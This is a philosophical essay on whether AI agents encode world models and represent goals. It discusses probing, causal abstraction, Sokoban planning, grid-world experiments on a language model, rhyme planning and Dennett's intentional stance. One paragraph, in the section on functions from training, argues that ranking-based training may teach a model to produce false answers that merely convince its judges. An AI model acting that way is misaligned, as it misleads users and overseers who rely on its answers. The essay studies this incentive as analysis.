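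If *k* is 6, the door has a 35 per cent chance of opening at most six times and a 65 per cent chance of opening more often, so the best choice is to turn right. If *k* is 7, the chances are 62 and 38 per cent, so the best choice is to turn left. We ask about each value of *k* in turn and find that the robot switches at 7. Richens and colleagues' procedure subtracts a half from that value and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65. With a hundred attempts, a perfect robot would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695.

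A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but only within limits. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative as long as that is at least half as likely as the other. For the sticky door, it could switch only at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts narrow these limits proportionally. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, getting to the door to push it and seeing the result, and the first turn adds one, so *N* attempts have a depth of 2*N* + 1.

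For very deep goals and a low failure rate, Richens and colleagues state that the error shrinks faster, as one term proportional to *δ*/√*n* plus another proportional to 1/*n*. Their appendix supports this. It gives the error for *N* attempts as roughly

*δ*√[π*p*(1 − *p*)/(8*N*)] + (1/*N*)(1/2 + √(2π)).

The √(2π) is twice what the previous line of the derivation implies, but this only makes the estimate more cautious. Using depth instead of attempts changes the constants but not the rate at which the error shrinks. For an outcome with a 50 per cent probability, a depth of 10,001 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives an error of about 0.001, compared with 0.0075 in the table. If the agent is perfect, the first term disappears and ten times the depth gives ten times the accuracy. For any fixed failure rate above zero, the first term eventually dominates as depth increases, and ten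 times the accuracy then requires a hundred times the depth.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

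This is good evidence that the procedure is robust, but not that agents without a built-in model acquire one. These agents had explicit models and planned with them, so although the procedure used only their choices, the information it recovered had been built in.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 2 shows that some competent agents don't need to encode these probabilities. If an agent's goals all have to come true immediately after its first action, its policy puts no limits on any single probability, even if the agent is perfect.

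To choose well between single actions, an agent needs to know only which is better. Suppose a robot has two buttons and must make a light come on at the next step. If both buttons work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 10 per cent of the time or 90. If the robot presses the left button, we learn that it works at least as often as the right one, but not how often either works. The longer bets differ because they make the robot compare how likely things are over many attempts.

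*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions, first by allowing the agent to choose at random. This makes its choices less informative. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its policy would reveal nothing. So the failure rate must be below one half. For a 50 per cent outcome with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. Recovering the probabilities also requires knowing how likely the agent is to choose each action, which a single choice doesn't show.

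Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. With ten attempts, "the door opens at most *k* times" can cover hundreds of different sequences, but each of Cifuentes's bets has only two, such as "the door opens once" and "the door stays shut four times in a row". Suppose that a perfect agent prefers the door opening once to its staying shut four times, but prefers its staying shut three times to its opening once. Then *p* is at least (1 − *p*)⁴ and at most (1 − *p*)³, so it is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't choose at random, the error with these bets shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

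The most surprising extension is to worlds that the agent can't fully observe. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds because there is no time limit. After its first turn, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door ten times. It can win the bet without ever knowing that it has. It needs only the probability that the door will open and enough arithmetic to choose a side.

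If the goals concerned what the robot observes rather than what actually happens, a robot that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about its world. Cifuentes also thinks the result might be false if speed were rewarded. The extension to hidden states therefore supports very few conclusions about animals, which can pursue a goal only through what they sense and usually have to hurry.

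### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model. This follows from their assumptions, but those assumptions exclude much of the behaviour that philosophers argue about. Brooks's can collector and *E. coli* looking for food both behave in a goal-directed way. The theorem does not apply to them because each pursues a single goal and cannot be given another task, such as betting on a door. It counts against Brooks only if he meant that an agent could learn to pursue almost any goal without picking up accurate information about its world.

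The theorem also depends on the agent being able to go back and try again, which may not be possible in the real world if, for example, a door breaks or a robot falls downstairs.

An agent can even satisfy the theorem while lacking knowledge we would expect from a good model. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent that knows how likely each combination is can pursue any goal in that room without knowing whether the temperature causes the reading or the other way round. It would need to know this if someone held a match to the thermometer. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what.

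The theorem assumes that the policy receives the goal as an input at every step. It doesn't cover how an agent gets a goal, remembers it or turns it into action, so it can't show that competent agents represent their goals.

The theorem also does not show that competent agents represent their surroundings. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it proves a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A railway timetable and a map of the line together let you work out how fast the trains go, but no entry in the timetable stands for a speed. Similarly, a robot's policy could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. We could use the robot's choices to work out the probability that the door opens, but no entry in the table would stand for that probability. Changing an entry would change only what the robot did for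 one goal and one history.

A robot could instead store the number 0.7 and use it to work out what to do. If an engineer changed the number to 0.3, the robot would bet differently on the door, choose other routes and perhaps bring a crowbar. The number can be wrong, and it guides many different actions because the robot uses it as an estimate about the door. That makes it a much better candidate for a representation than anything in the table.

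A realist can reply that no real agent could be a table like this. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would soon be too large to build. An agent with limited memory has to find something its responses have in common, and the probabilities are an obvious choice. This is a good argument, and it is close to Wentworth's point that limited memory can force a regulator to keep a model. But Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't include memory limits, so the argument goes beyond what they have proved. A compact agent might also do nearly as well with a mixture of shortcuts in place of the probabilities.

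A further difficulty is that a representation can be wrong, but an agent that was badly wrong about its world would fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can also recover an agent's mistaken model if the agent acts consistently with it. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by changing its inner states and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because behaving consistently after such changes already amounts to having a causal model of the world. The reasoning would be circular if researchers assumed this consistency, but they can test for it. For example, an engineer might change the robot's 0.7 to 0.3 and find that it treats the door exactly as before,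 because it never used the number to choose.

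## Do AI systems that pursue goals represent them?

An engineer who stores a robot's goal as a number, such as 0.7, knows which number to change to alter the goal. Nobody writes such a number into a trained neural network. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections over a huge number of examples until its outputs are good enough, without anyone deciding what the units between input and output should represent. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether it represents its goal. They have a great advantage over people who study rats or octopuses, because they can record the activity of every unit and change any of them.

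### What a probe can and can't show

The usual first step is *probing*. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record its activity at some point inside, and train a small decoder to predict something from the recordings, such as whether a door in a game is locked. A linear probe, the simplest kind, gives each possible answer *k* the score

*l*<sub>k</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub> · *g*,

where *g* is the list of recorded activity values and *w*<sub>k</sub> is a list of weights for that answer. The probe's guess is the answer with the highest score.

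A successful probe may have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, a probe that could play chess would produce the best move even if the network had only copied the board. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and training a second probe on the raw input. If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's success doesn't show that the network computed the answer.

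A network may contain information without using it. The wear on a car's tyres carries information about how far the car has travelled, but the car doesn't use it to navigate. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

### When does a network follow a procedure?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this idea precise. Its example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals, who see two pairs of objects and have to decide whether the pairs match. The pairs match if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. So two circles match two stars, and a circle and a square match a star and a moon, but two circles don't match a star and a moon.

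One could solve the task by checking whether the first pair is the same (*B*<sub>1</sub>), checking whether the second pair is the same (*B*<sub>2</sub>), and then comparing the two results. Suppose that a network receives the four objects as numbers *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub>, and that two of its units have the activities

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>).

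Both activities are zero if the first two objects are the same, and one is above zero if they differ, so together the two units indicate the answer to *B*<sub>1</sub>.

To test whether the network uses them that way, we can show it two pairs, each with two different members, for which the right answer is "match". Before it finishes, we replace the values of *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> with those from an input whose first pair had identical members. With that result for the first pair, the procedure gives "no match". If the network does too, and gives the same answer as the procedure after every other swap of this kind, the procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

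In general, let *L* be the network and *H* the procedure. We need a translation *τ* from states of the network to states of the procedure, and a translation *ω* from changes to the network to changes to the procedure. The procedure abstracts the network if, for every change *i* that we allow,

*τ*(*L* after change *i*) = *H* after change *ω*(*i*).

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this example. In earlier work on a network that had learned the matching task, Geiger and other collaborators couldn't find a set of units that corresponded to *B*<sub>1</sub>. They found the procedure only after rotating the space of possible activity, so that they treated weighted mixtures of units as the network's parts.

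But if we allow translations of any complexity, the test becomes worthless. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task under some translation. The thermostat raised the same problem, since an observer could always find beliefs in it. Geiger and colleagues think we should ask which explanations generalise and predict. For example, a translation that researchers find using one set of inputs ought to predict how their changes to the network will affect it on new inputs.

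They also adopt three conditions for a state to represent something in a task: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. The two units meet all three, because overwriting them makes the network wrong about the first pair, so it answers incorrectly.

### A plan that nobody built in

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. They trained it on 250 million moves by rewarding success. The network is "model-free", meaning its design includes no separate part for predicting what each move will do.

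Their probes predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square again, whether it would push a box off that square, and the direction of each move. Each probe had only 160 weights and received only the activity belonging to one square, yet it did far better than probes that received the board itself.

The researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly formed connected paths, many from a box to a target. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some puzzles, a path led towards a blocked route and then changed to a longer one, or a box's path switched to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

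They then built puzzles with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity of squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. There were 200 puzzles in which the agent itself had two routes, and 200 in which a box did:

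| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe's weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes often worked too, so disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random weights hardly ever worked. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent's other arrows also changed to fit the new route, as they should if the agent had formed a different plan.

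This is strong evidence that the arrows guide the agent. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples of paths improving. Still, the experiment goes beyond the world-model theorem, which shows only that one can work out information from a competent agent's choices. The researchers found the information in particular places and changed the agent's behaviour by altering it.

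### Maps, plans and useless keys

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, partly because its size was manageable. It is much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what AI systems in general can do.

The model received a grid drawn in text characters and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more poor moves on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and goal made no significant difference.

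Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its poor moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games.

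The model's behaviour around useless keys shows that a goal of reaching the square doesn't fully explain what it does. Runs with a locked door can't show this, because the model needs the key to reach the square. The model might have a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or it might simply be drawn to the letter that marks a key.

To look for an inner map, the researchers recorded the model's activity just before it began to write out its reasoning. From this activity and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted what was in the square. A probe with a middle layer was right about 70 per cent of the time. On grids where its accuracy was 76 per cent, a linear probe's was 39 per cent. The decoded maps were blurry and often showed the goal in several neighbouring squares, but the best guess was on average less than two squares from the real goal.

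The researchers then compared the model's moves with these maps. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were poor on the real grid would have been good on the decoded map. This suggests that the model sometimes makes sensible moves based on a mistaken map. But there are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some of these moves could fit the decoded map by chance.

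A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Just before the model began reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the first five right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1 per cent of the time. However, paths often contain straight stretches, so a decoder could beat random guessing just by detecting that the goal was far to the right and answering "right" five times. After the model had reasoned, the decoder's accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent for the next move but fell for longer sequences.

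The evidence that the model *uses* these maps and plans is much weaker than in Sokoban. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model answered. Changing a single layer at the places where they had decoded the maps had no effect.

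### The gap between belief and action

In October 2026, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked how well the same model's moves fit the information inside it. They used a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door, and collected 3,194 moves from 200 runs. Their probes did well on situations that they hadn't seen in training:

| What the probe decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
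|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent had the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's square, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

From the model's choices, the researchers also estimated a value *g* for each situation it could move into. The belief-action gap for a move *a* is

*R* = max<sub>a′</sub> E[*g*(after *a*′)] − E[*g*(after *a*)],

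where E is the average over the places the agent might be, weighted by the probe's probabilities. *R* is zero if the model chose the best move given its decoded beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded location became less precise. The model therefore seems to choose better after reasoning for some reason other than a clearer idea of where it is.

But these numbers depend on the estimated values, which weren't very accurate. In new situations, the estimates predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked separately whether the way was blocked. They present these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell how common they are.

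The researchers then tried to change the model's moves. Changing its written reasoning was very effective. They added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct and made it choose immediately. If the model had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would eventually make, it always switched to the move in the sentence. If that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

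Changing its inner activity had much less effect. The researchers changed the activity at the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning so far. Adding activity associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random change of the same size. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from a different decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

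As Okcu and colleagues themselves say, their failed edits don't show that the model leaves the information about its location unused. The researchers chose those 12 tokens because a probe there could measure how strongly the model favoured one move over the others, not because of what the tokens revealed about location. They may not be the right place to edit the model's location information.

### Planning the end of a line

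Verse is a neater test of planning, because a poet often needs to have a rhyme in mind before choosing the words that lead up to it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Before it began that line, its activity included patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although this didn't rhyme.

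*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments on rhymes, the effects varied between models and depended on where researchers intervened. It also describes a stricter standard for planning, under which changing the inner state must affect the words that prepare for the target as well as the target itself. The line that ended in "green" meets this standard because its earlier words changed too.

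Jung and colleagues looked for longer-range planning in 2,000 stories by four models. They trained probes to predict what kinds of events would follow, such as a change in a relationship or in a character's feelings. The probes beat a simple baseline for at least four events ahead. But compared with predictors that saw only the story so far, they had a reliable advantage only for the next event. Much of what looks like a plan for later events may therefore just be predictable from the story so far.

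Researchers also tried to make the models write more or fewer events involving relationships. This worked in OLMo with stronger interventions, but not in a pilot test on Gemma, although the probes predicted Gemma's next event about as well as OLMo's. How easily researchers can read a state is therefore a poor guide to whether they can use it to control the model.

### Which of these states are about a goal?

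Ward's test for representing a goal is whether one state can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. The planned rhyme seems to pass. Changing the pattern from "rabbit" to "green" changes how the line ends, and the words leading to that ending depend on what the model has already written. The goal is small and short-lived, but the model arranges its other words to reach a result that doesn't exist yet.

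In Sokoban, the arrows for boxes are also good candidates. To push a box to the right, the agent must first get to its left side, and the moves this takes depend on where the agent is standing and what is in the way. An arrow for the agent's own next step is closer to a trigger, because it leads to just one move. But the box arrows represent steps towards solving the puzzle, not the overall goal of having every box on a target. Bush and colleagues trained the network only for that goal, and they didn't identify a state that would make it pursue a different one, such as keeping the targets clear. As with Beer's agent, the overall goal may have been only in the scoring rule.

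The decoded maps of the grid world show where the "goal" is, but they represent the surroundings rather than a goal. The model would need the same map if a user told it to stay away from that square. Whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open are also facts about the current situation. The decoded sequences of moves are closer to directive states, but a list of moves isn't a goal either. A state that produced "right, right, up" regardless of where the goal was would fail Ward's test.

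The obvious explanation for why GPT-OSS-20B heads for the goal square is the instruction in its prompt. When researchers rotate the grid or swap the start and the goal, the same instruction leads to different moves, and the model reaches the square about equally often. The instruction therefore passes Ward's test, as a builder's blueprint does. But it is a piece of text, and the model still has to treat it as an instruction, just as Benedetta would have to with a note on her hand. Something inside the model must connect the words to its pursuit of the goal, and these experiments haven't identified it.

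Researchers could look for a represented goal by finding activity in the model that differs between the prompts "go to the goal" and "go to the key". If they swapped this activity without changing the prompt, and the model then took a sensible route to the key from any starting point, that would be good evidence that the model represents its goal. The same experiment might explain the useless keys by showing whether a weaker version of the "go to the key" activity is present when the prompt doesn't mention fetching the key.

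### Functions from training

Even if researchers found such a state, it might have no content of its own, like ink on a page, which means something only because people read it that way. Teleosemantics offers a test, since it says that content depends on functions, which selection or learning can supply.

Training looks a lot like selection. In Sokoban, it strengthened the connections that led to solved puzzles and weakened others, so the arrows probably exist because they helped to get boxes onto targets. If so, their function is to guide pushes, and a plan for a push that never happens is unfulfilled.

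Language models are a harder case because many of them learn only from text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything to the computer itself. He compared the problem to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, which defines every word using only more Chinese words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about language models, which turn words into long lists of numbers, or vectors. They argue that some of these models' inner states have intrinsic content, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

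One of the two requirements Coelho Mollo and Millière set for representation is that a state must carry information about something in the world. Text can provide this information indirectly, because people write about what they have seen and done. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because a chain of testimony leads back to someone who has. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in that chain.

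Second, the state must have a suitable history of learning or selection. Learning to predict the next word seems to give a model functions that concern only words, but companies usually train chatbots further. People rank several answers to the same question, partly by how truthful they are, and the company adjusts the model to produce answers that they would rank highly. Inner states that helped the model to answer truthfully survive this process because of how they relate to the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false one is a genuine misrepresentation.

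This argument has the same weakness as the theories about the frog. The people who rank answers can reward only what *seems* true to them. A speck of mud doesn't feed a frog, but a false answer that convinces the person judging it earns the model full reward. The states that survive training might therefore have the function of tracking what people will accept. This matters much more on questions people can't check than on simple ones, such as the capital of France, where they can recognise the true answer. The argument works better where success depends on the facts themselves, for example if the training rewards a program only when it runs.

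Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the game Othello from lists of moves, and found that it kept track of the board in a way that affected its predictions. Although the network never saw a board, tracking one helped it predict. The argument is most convincing for games like this, where the state of the board strictly determines which moves are legal.

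Some language models represent words for similar colours in similar ways. This correspondence counts towards content only if the model also has the right connections and history, because one can find a correspondence between almost any two sets of things.

### History, bodies and stakes

Some critics say that a history of learning from text can only connect words with other words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on an underwater telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and send its own replies. But it has never seen a coconut, so its replies about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues similarly that, for models trained only on text, truth and reference are part of the practice of using language,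 not links to anything outside it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that what matters is whether a state connects with things in the world, but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

The octopus is less of a problem for teleosemantics than it seems. Its messages may seem empty to us because it doesn't understand them, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a language model's inner states are about things, not that the model understands anything or has a mind. An inner state can be about something without any understanding, as when states in early vision represent edges.

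Giving an AI system a body might make the difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière test this idea by imagining a device that records everything people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to continue these recordings would have far more sensory information than any language model, but it would still be learning to continue recordings that other creatures had produced. Attaching a language model to a robot may not help either if the model only turns spoken requests into commands. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot systems are more interesting because their training combines perception and action. Training keeps some of these systems' inner states because they help the robot act successfully, which makes those states more like an animal's.

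A reader of that post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the settings of an ordinary industrial controller to make it work well, and that a human decides what counts as success in both cases. The point about human judgement isn't decisive. Shepherds have bred dogs according to human ideas of good herding, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is still its own. The comparison with the controller is more troubling, because it suggests that if training is enough for content, many simple machines have content too. One could answer by also requiring states to pass Ward's test, which the planned rhyme would pass and a simple controller's settings probably wouldn't.

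Others think that a state has content only if something is at stake for the system. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, whose proposal Sprevak and Fallon summarise, would begin an account of content with what is good or bad for an organism's continued existence. Giving a false answer has no comparable effect on a chatbot. Errors changed its connections during training, but unless training resumes, its next conversation will start from the same connections. This is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to the model, and Barandiaran and Rama would probably deny that its goals are its own. But it doesn't follow that none of its states stand for anything, because a line that should have ended in "green" can still fail to, whether or not the model has anything to lose.

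If language models have content, it may not match ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features of the world that people have no word for, because their training differs so much from human learning. The model's attraction to the useless keys might be a small example. It could be drawn to something like *an object that usually advances a game*, which includes keys whether or not there is a door.

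### Does the word mean the same thing in AI?

The philosophers Nina Poth and Annika Schuster think that these debates often conflate different uses of "representation". According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Poth and Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the concepts that apply in cognitive science and to scientific models. The differences concern what content a representation has, whether it can misrepresent, and how a system uses it.

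In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activity that encodes the input, even if the pattern can't be wrong and the network doesn't use it. In this sense, GPT-OSS-20B represents the grid as soon as a probe can decode it. A philosopher would first want to know whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

But not all AI researchers use the word so loosely. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information, that the system use it, and that it can be wrong, which is close to the standard philosophers apply to representations in a rat's brain. So Poth and Schuster's point is a good reason to check what each study means by "representation", but it doesn't show that networks lack representations in the stricter sense. The maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B haven't been shown to meet that stricter standard, while there is much better evidence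 that the box arrows in Sokoban and the planned rhyme do.

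## Are beliefs and goals in the system or in the observer's description?

Researchers had to look inside a language model to find the rhyme it was planning. Dennett thinks we can find out what something believes and wants without looking inside it, because having beliefs and goals means behaving in ways we can predict by attributing them. If he is right, a system could really have a goal without any inner state that represents it.

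### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, you use the laws of physics to trace the electricity through the computer's circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long in practice. From the *design stance*, you assume each part does its job and work out the move from the program's instructions. From the *intentional stance*, you assume the computer has certain information and goals, and work out the most rational move.

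If you leave your queen undefended against a chess computer, you can predict that it will take the queen, even if you know nothing about its program. You only need to assume that the computer is trying to win and has the information that the queen is undefended. This prediction from the intentional stance is riskier than one from the design stance. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks, and an intentional-stance prediction can also fail because the program plays badly. Dennett still thought the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's moves, because the best programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

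We also predict what animals will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. If a mouse can see a cat by one hole and cheese by another, we expect it to go for the cheese. We infer its beliefs partly from its desires, and vice versa. Dennett accepts that this is circular but says that the creature's needs, its behaviour and the effects of natural selection constrain what we can attribute to it. These constraints can fail, though. If the mouse runs towards the cat, we may decide that it didn't see the cat, and if we always explain away failed predictions like this, we aren't predicting anything.

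In 1971, Dennett said that the decision to take the intentional stance "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". This makes goals sound like a convenient fiction, because he claimed only that we could predict a chess computer's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, not that it really had them.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs and goals are more than an observer's description. Sending an exact copy of a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if you send it dot by dot. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, you can send that rule instead. If a few dots break the rule, you can list them. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, so ten exceptions add only about 100 bits. Dennett says that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it piece by piece,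 whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. The rule doesn't refer to movement, but some groups of cells travel across the grid. One can build a computer out of such groups, and it could play chess. It would take up trillions of cells, yet someone who knew it was a chess computer could predict its next move by looking for a good one. For Dennett, the pattern is real because using it takes vastly less work than calculating every cell. He notes that astrologers also describe patterns, but have made money only by selling them, never by betting on them.

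A pattern in a system's behaviour can be real even if nothing inside the system represents it. Birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. A chess program might regularly bring its queen out early, although none of its instructions mentions doing so. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks this goes well beyond the evidence, because many small processes can together produce orderly behaviour even if none of them represents the pattern.

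A drawback of this view is that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both are usually right, but Brown sometimes expects her to order steak when Jones expects lobster, and they are right about equally often when they disagree. Dennett says there may be no further fact about which theory describes her real beliefs. Similarly, Virgo and colleagues' theorem allows an observer to attribute two different sets of beliefs to one thermostat.

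The view that beliefs and goals are in the observer's description is easier to accept for a thermostat than for an animal that researchers have looked inside. When researchers activated FC2 cells in a fruit fly's brain, the fly turned as needed to head in a new direction. An observer could describe the fly differently, but would still have to explain why activating those cells changed where it went.

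### The giant table and the puppet

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, their machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. We could predict its answers well from the intentional stance, even though it only looks them up.

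Block says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent just because their minds work differently from ours. He objects only to some kinds of processing, such as looking up responses in a table.

This machine, like a robot that looks up its every action in a table, would be too large to build. If a person could choose from just 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need replies for 10<sup>90</sup> different conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to treat conversation as *evidence* that a system has a more compact way of producing its answers. But the claim that having a mind is nothing more than behaving in the right way still fails, because a machine that is merely possible is enough to refute it.

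A puppet raises a similar problem. Children who can't see the strings correctly predict that the puppet will run from the crocodile. Dennett could reply that the pattern belongs to the puppet and puppeteer together. If we say that the puppeteer wants to entertain the children, we can also predict that the puppet will stop running when they leave. This is a better description, but to find it we had to learn how the puppet's movements come about.

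In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) asks what practical difference it would make if a system's states had meaning of their own. He was working with engineers at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog. If a philosopher told the engineers that Cog lacked "intrinsic intentionality", they would want to know what it would therefore fail to do. They would be hard to convince that it lacked anything if it could find a thorn in its finger and pull it out. The challenge is fair, and experimenters can partly meet it with Ward's test. If they hold the robot's hand still, a robot that represents the goal should find another way to remove the thorn, but so would a robot with a vast lookup table that covered every such case.

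### Real states, optional meanings

Egan agrees with realists that the brain contains real vehicles, but she thinks that content belongs to our explanations. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, set out the view she defends in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. On this view, a scientist identifies the relevant physical states and the mathematical function they compute, then adds an "intentional gloss" that connects the computation to the world outside. Egan considers the gloss useful but doesn't count it as part of the theory.

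On Egan's view, the neurons of a desert ant going home really do add up something like distances and directions, and saying that the total is about the nest is the gloss. The gloss helps us see why this sum gets the ant home, but the sum would be the same if the circuit were adding up forces on a bridge. Egan's view also makes it unnecessary to settle the long argument over whether a frog's state represents flies or small dark things. A biologist could say flies when explaining how frogs feed, and small dark things when explaining how they see.

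Mace and Roskies object that nothing marks out in advance which neural activity is the vehicle. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something, such as a stimulus, and then revise their ideas about the vehicle and its content together. They may start by treating one cell's firing rate as the vehicle and end up with the timing of activity across a whole population. If they need content to identify the vehicle, it seems arbitrary to leave content out of the theory. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have to either become a realist about content or extend her pragmatism to vehicles.

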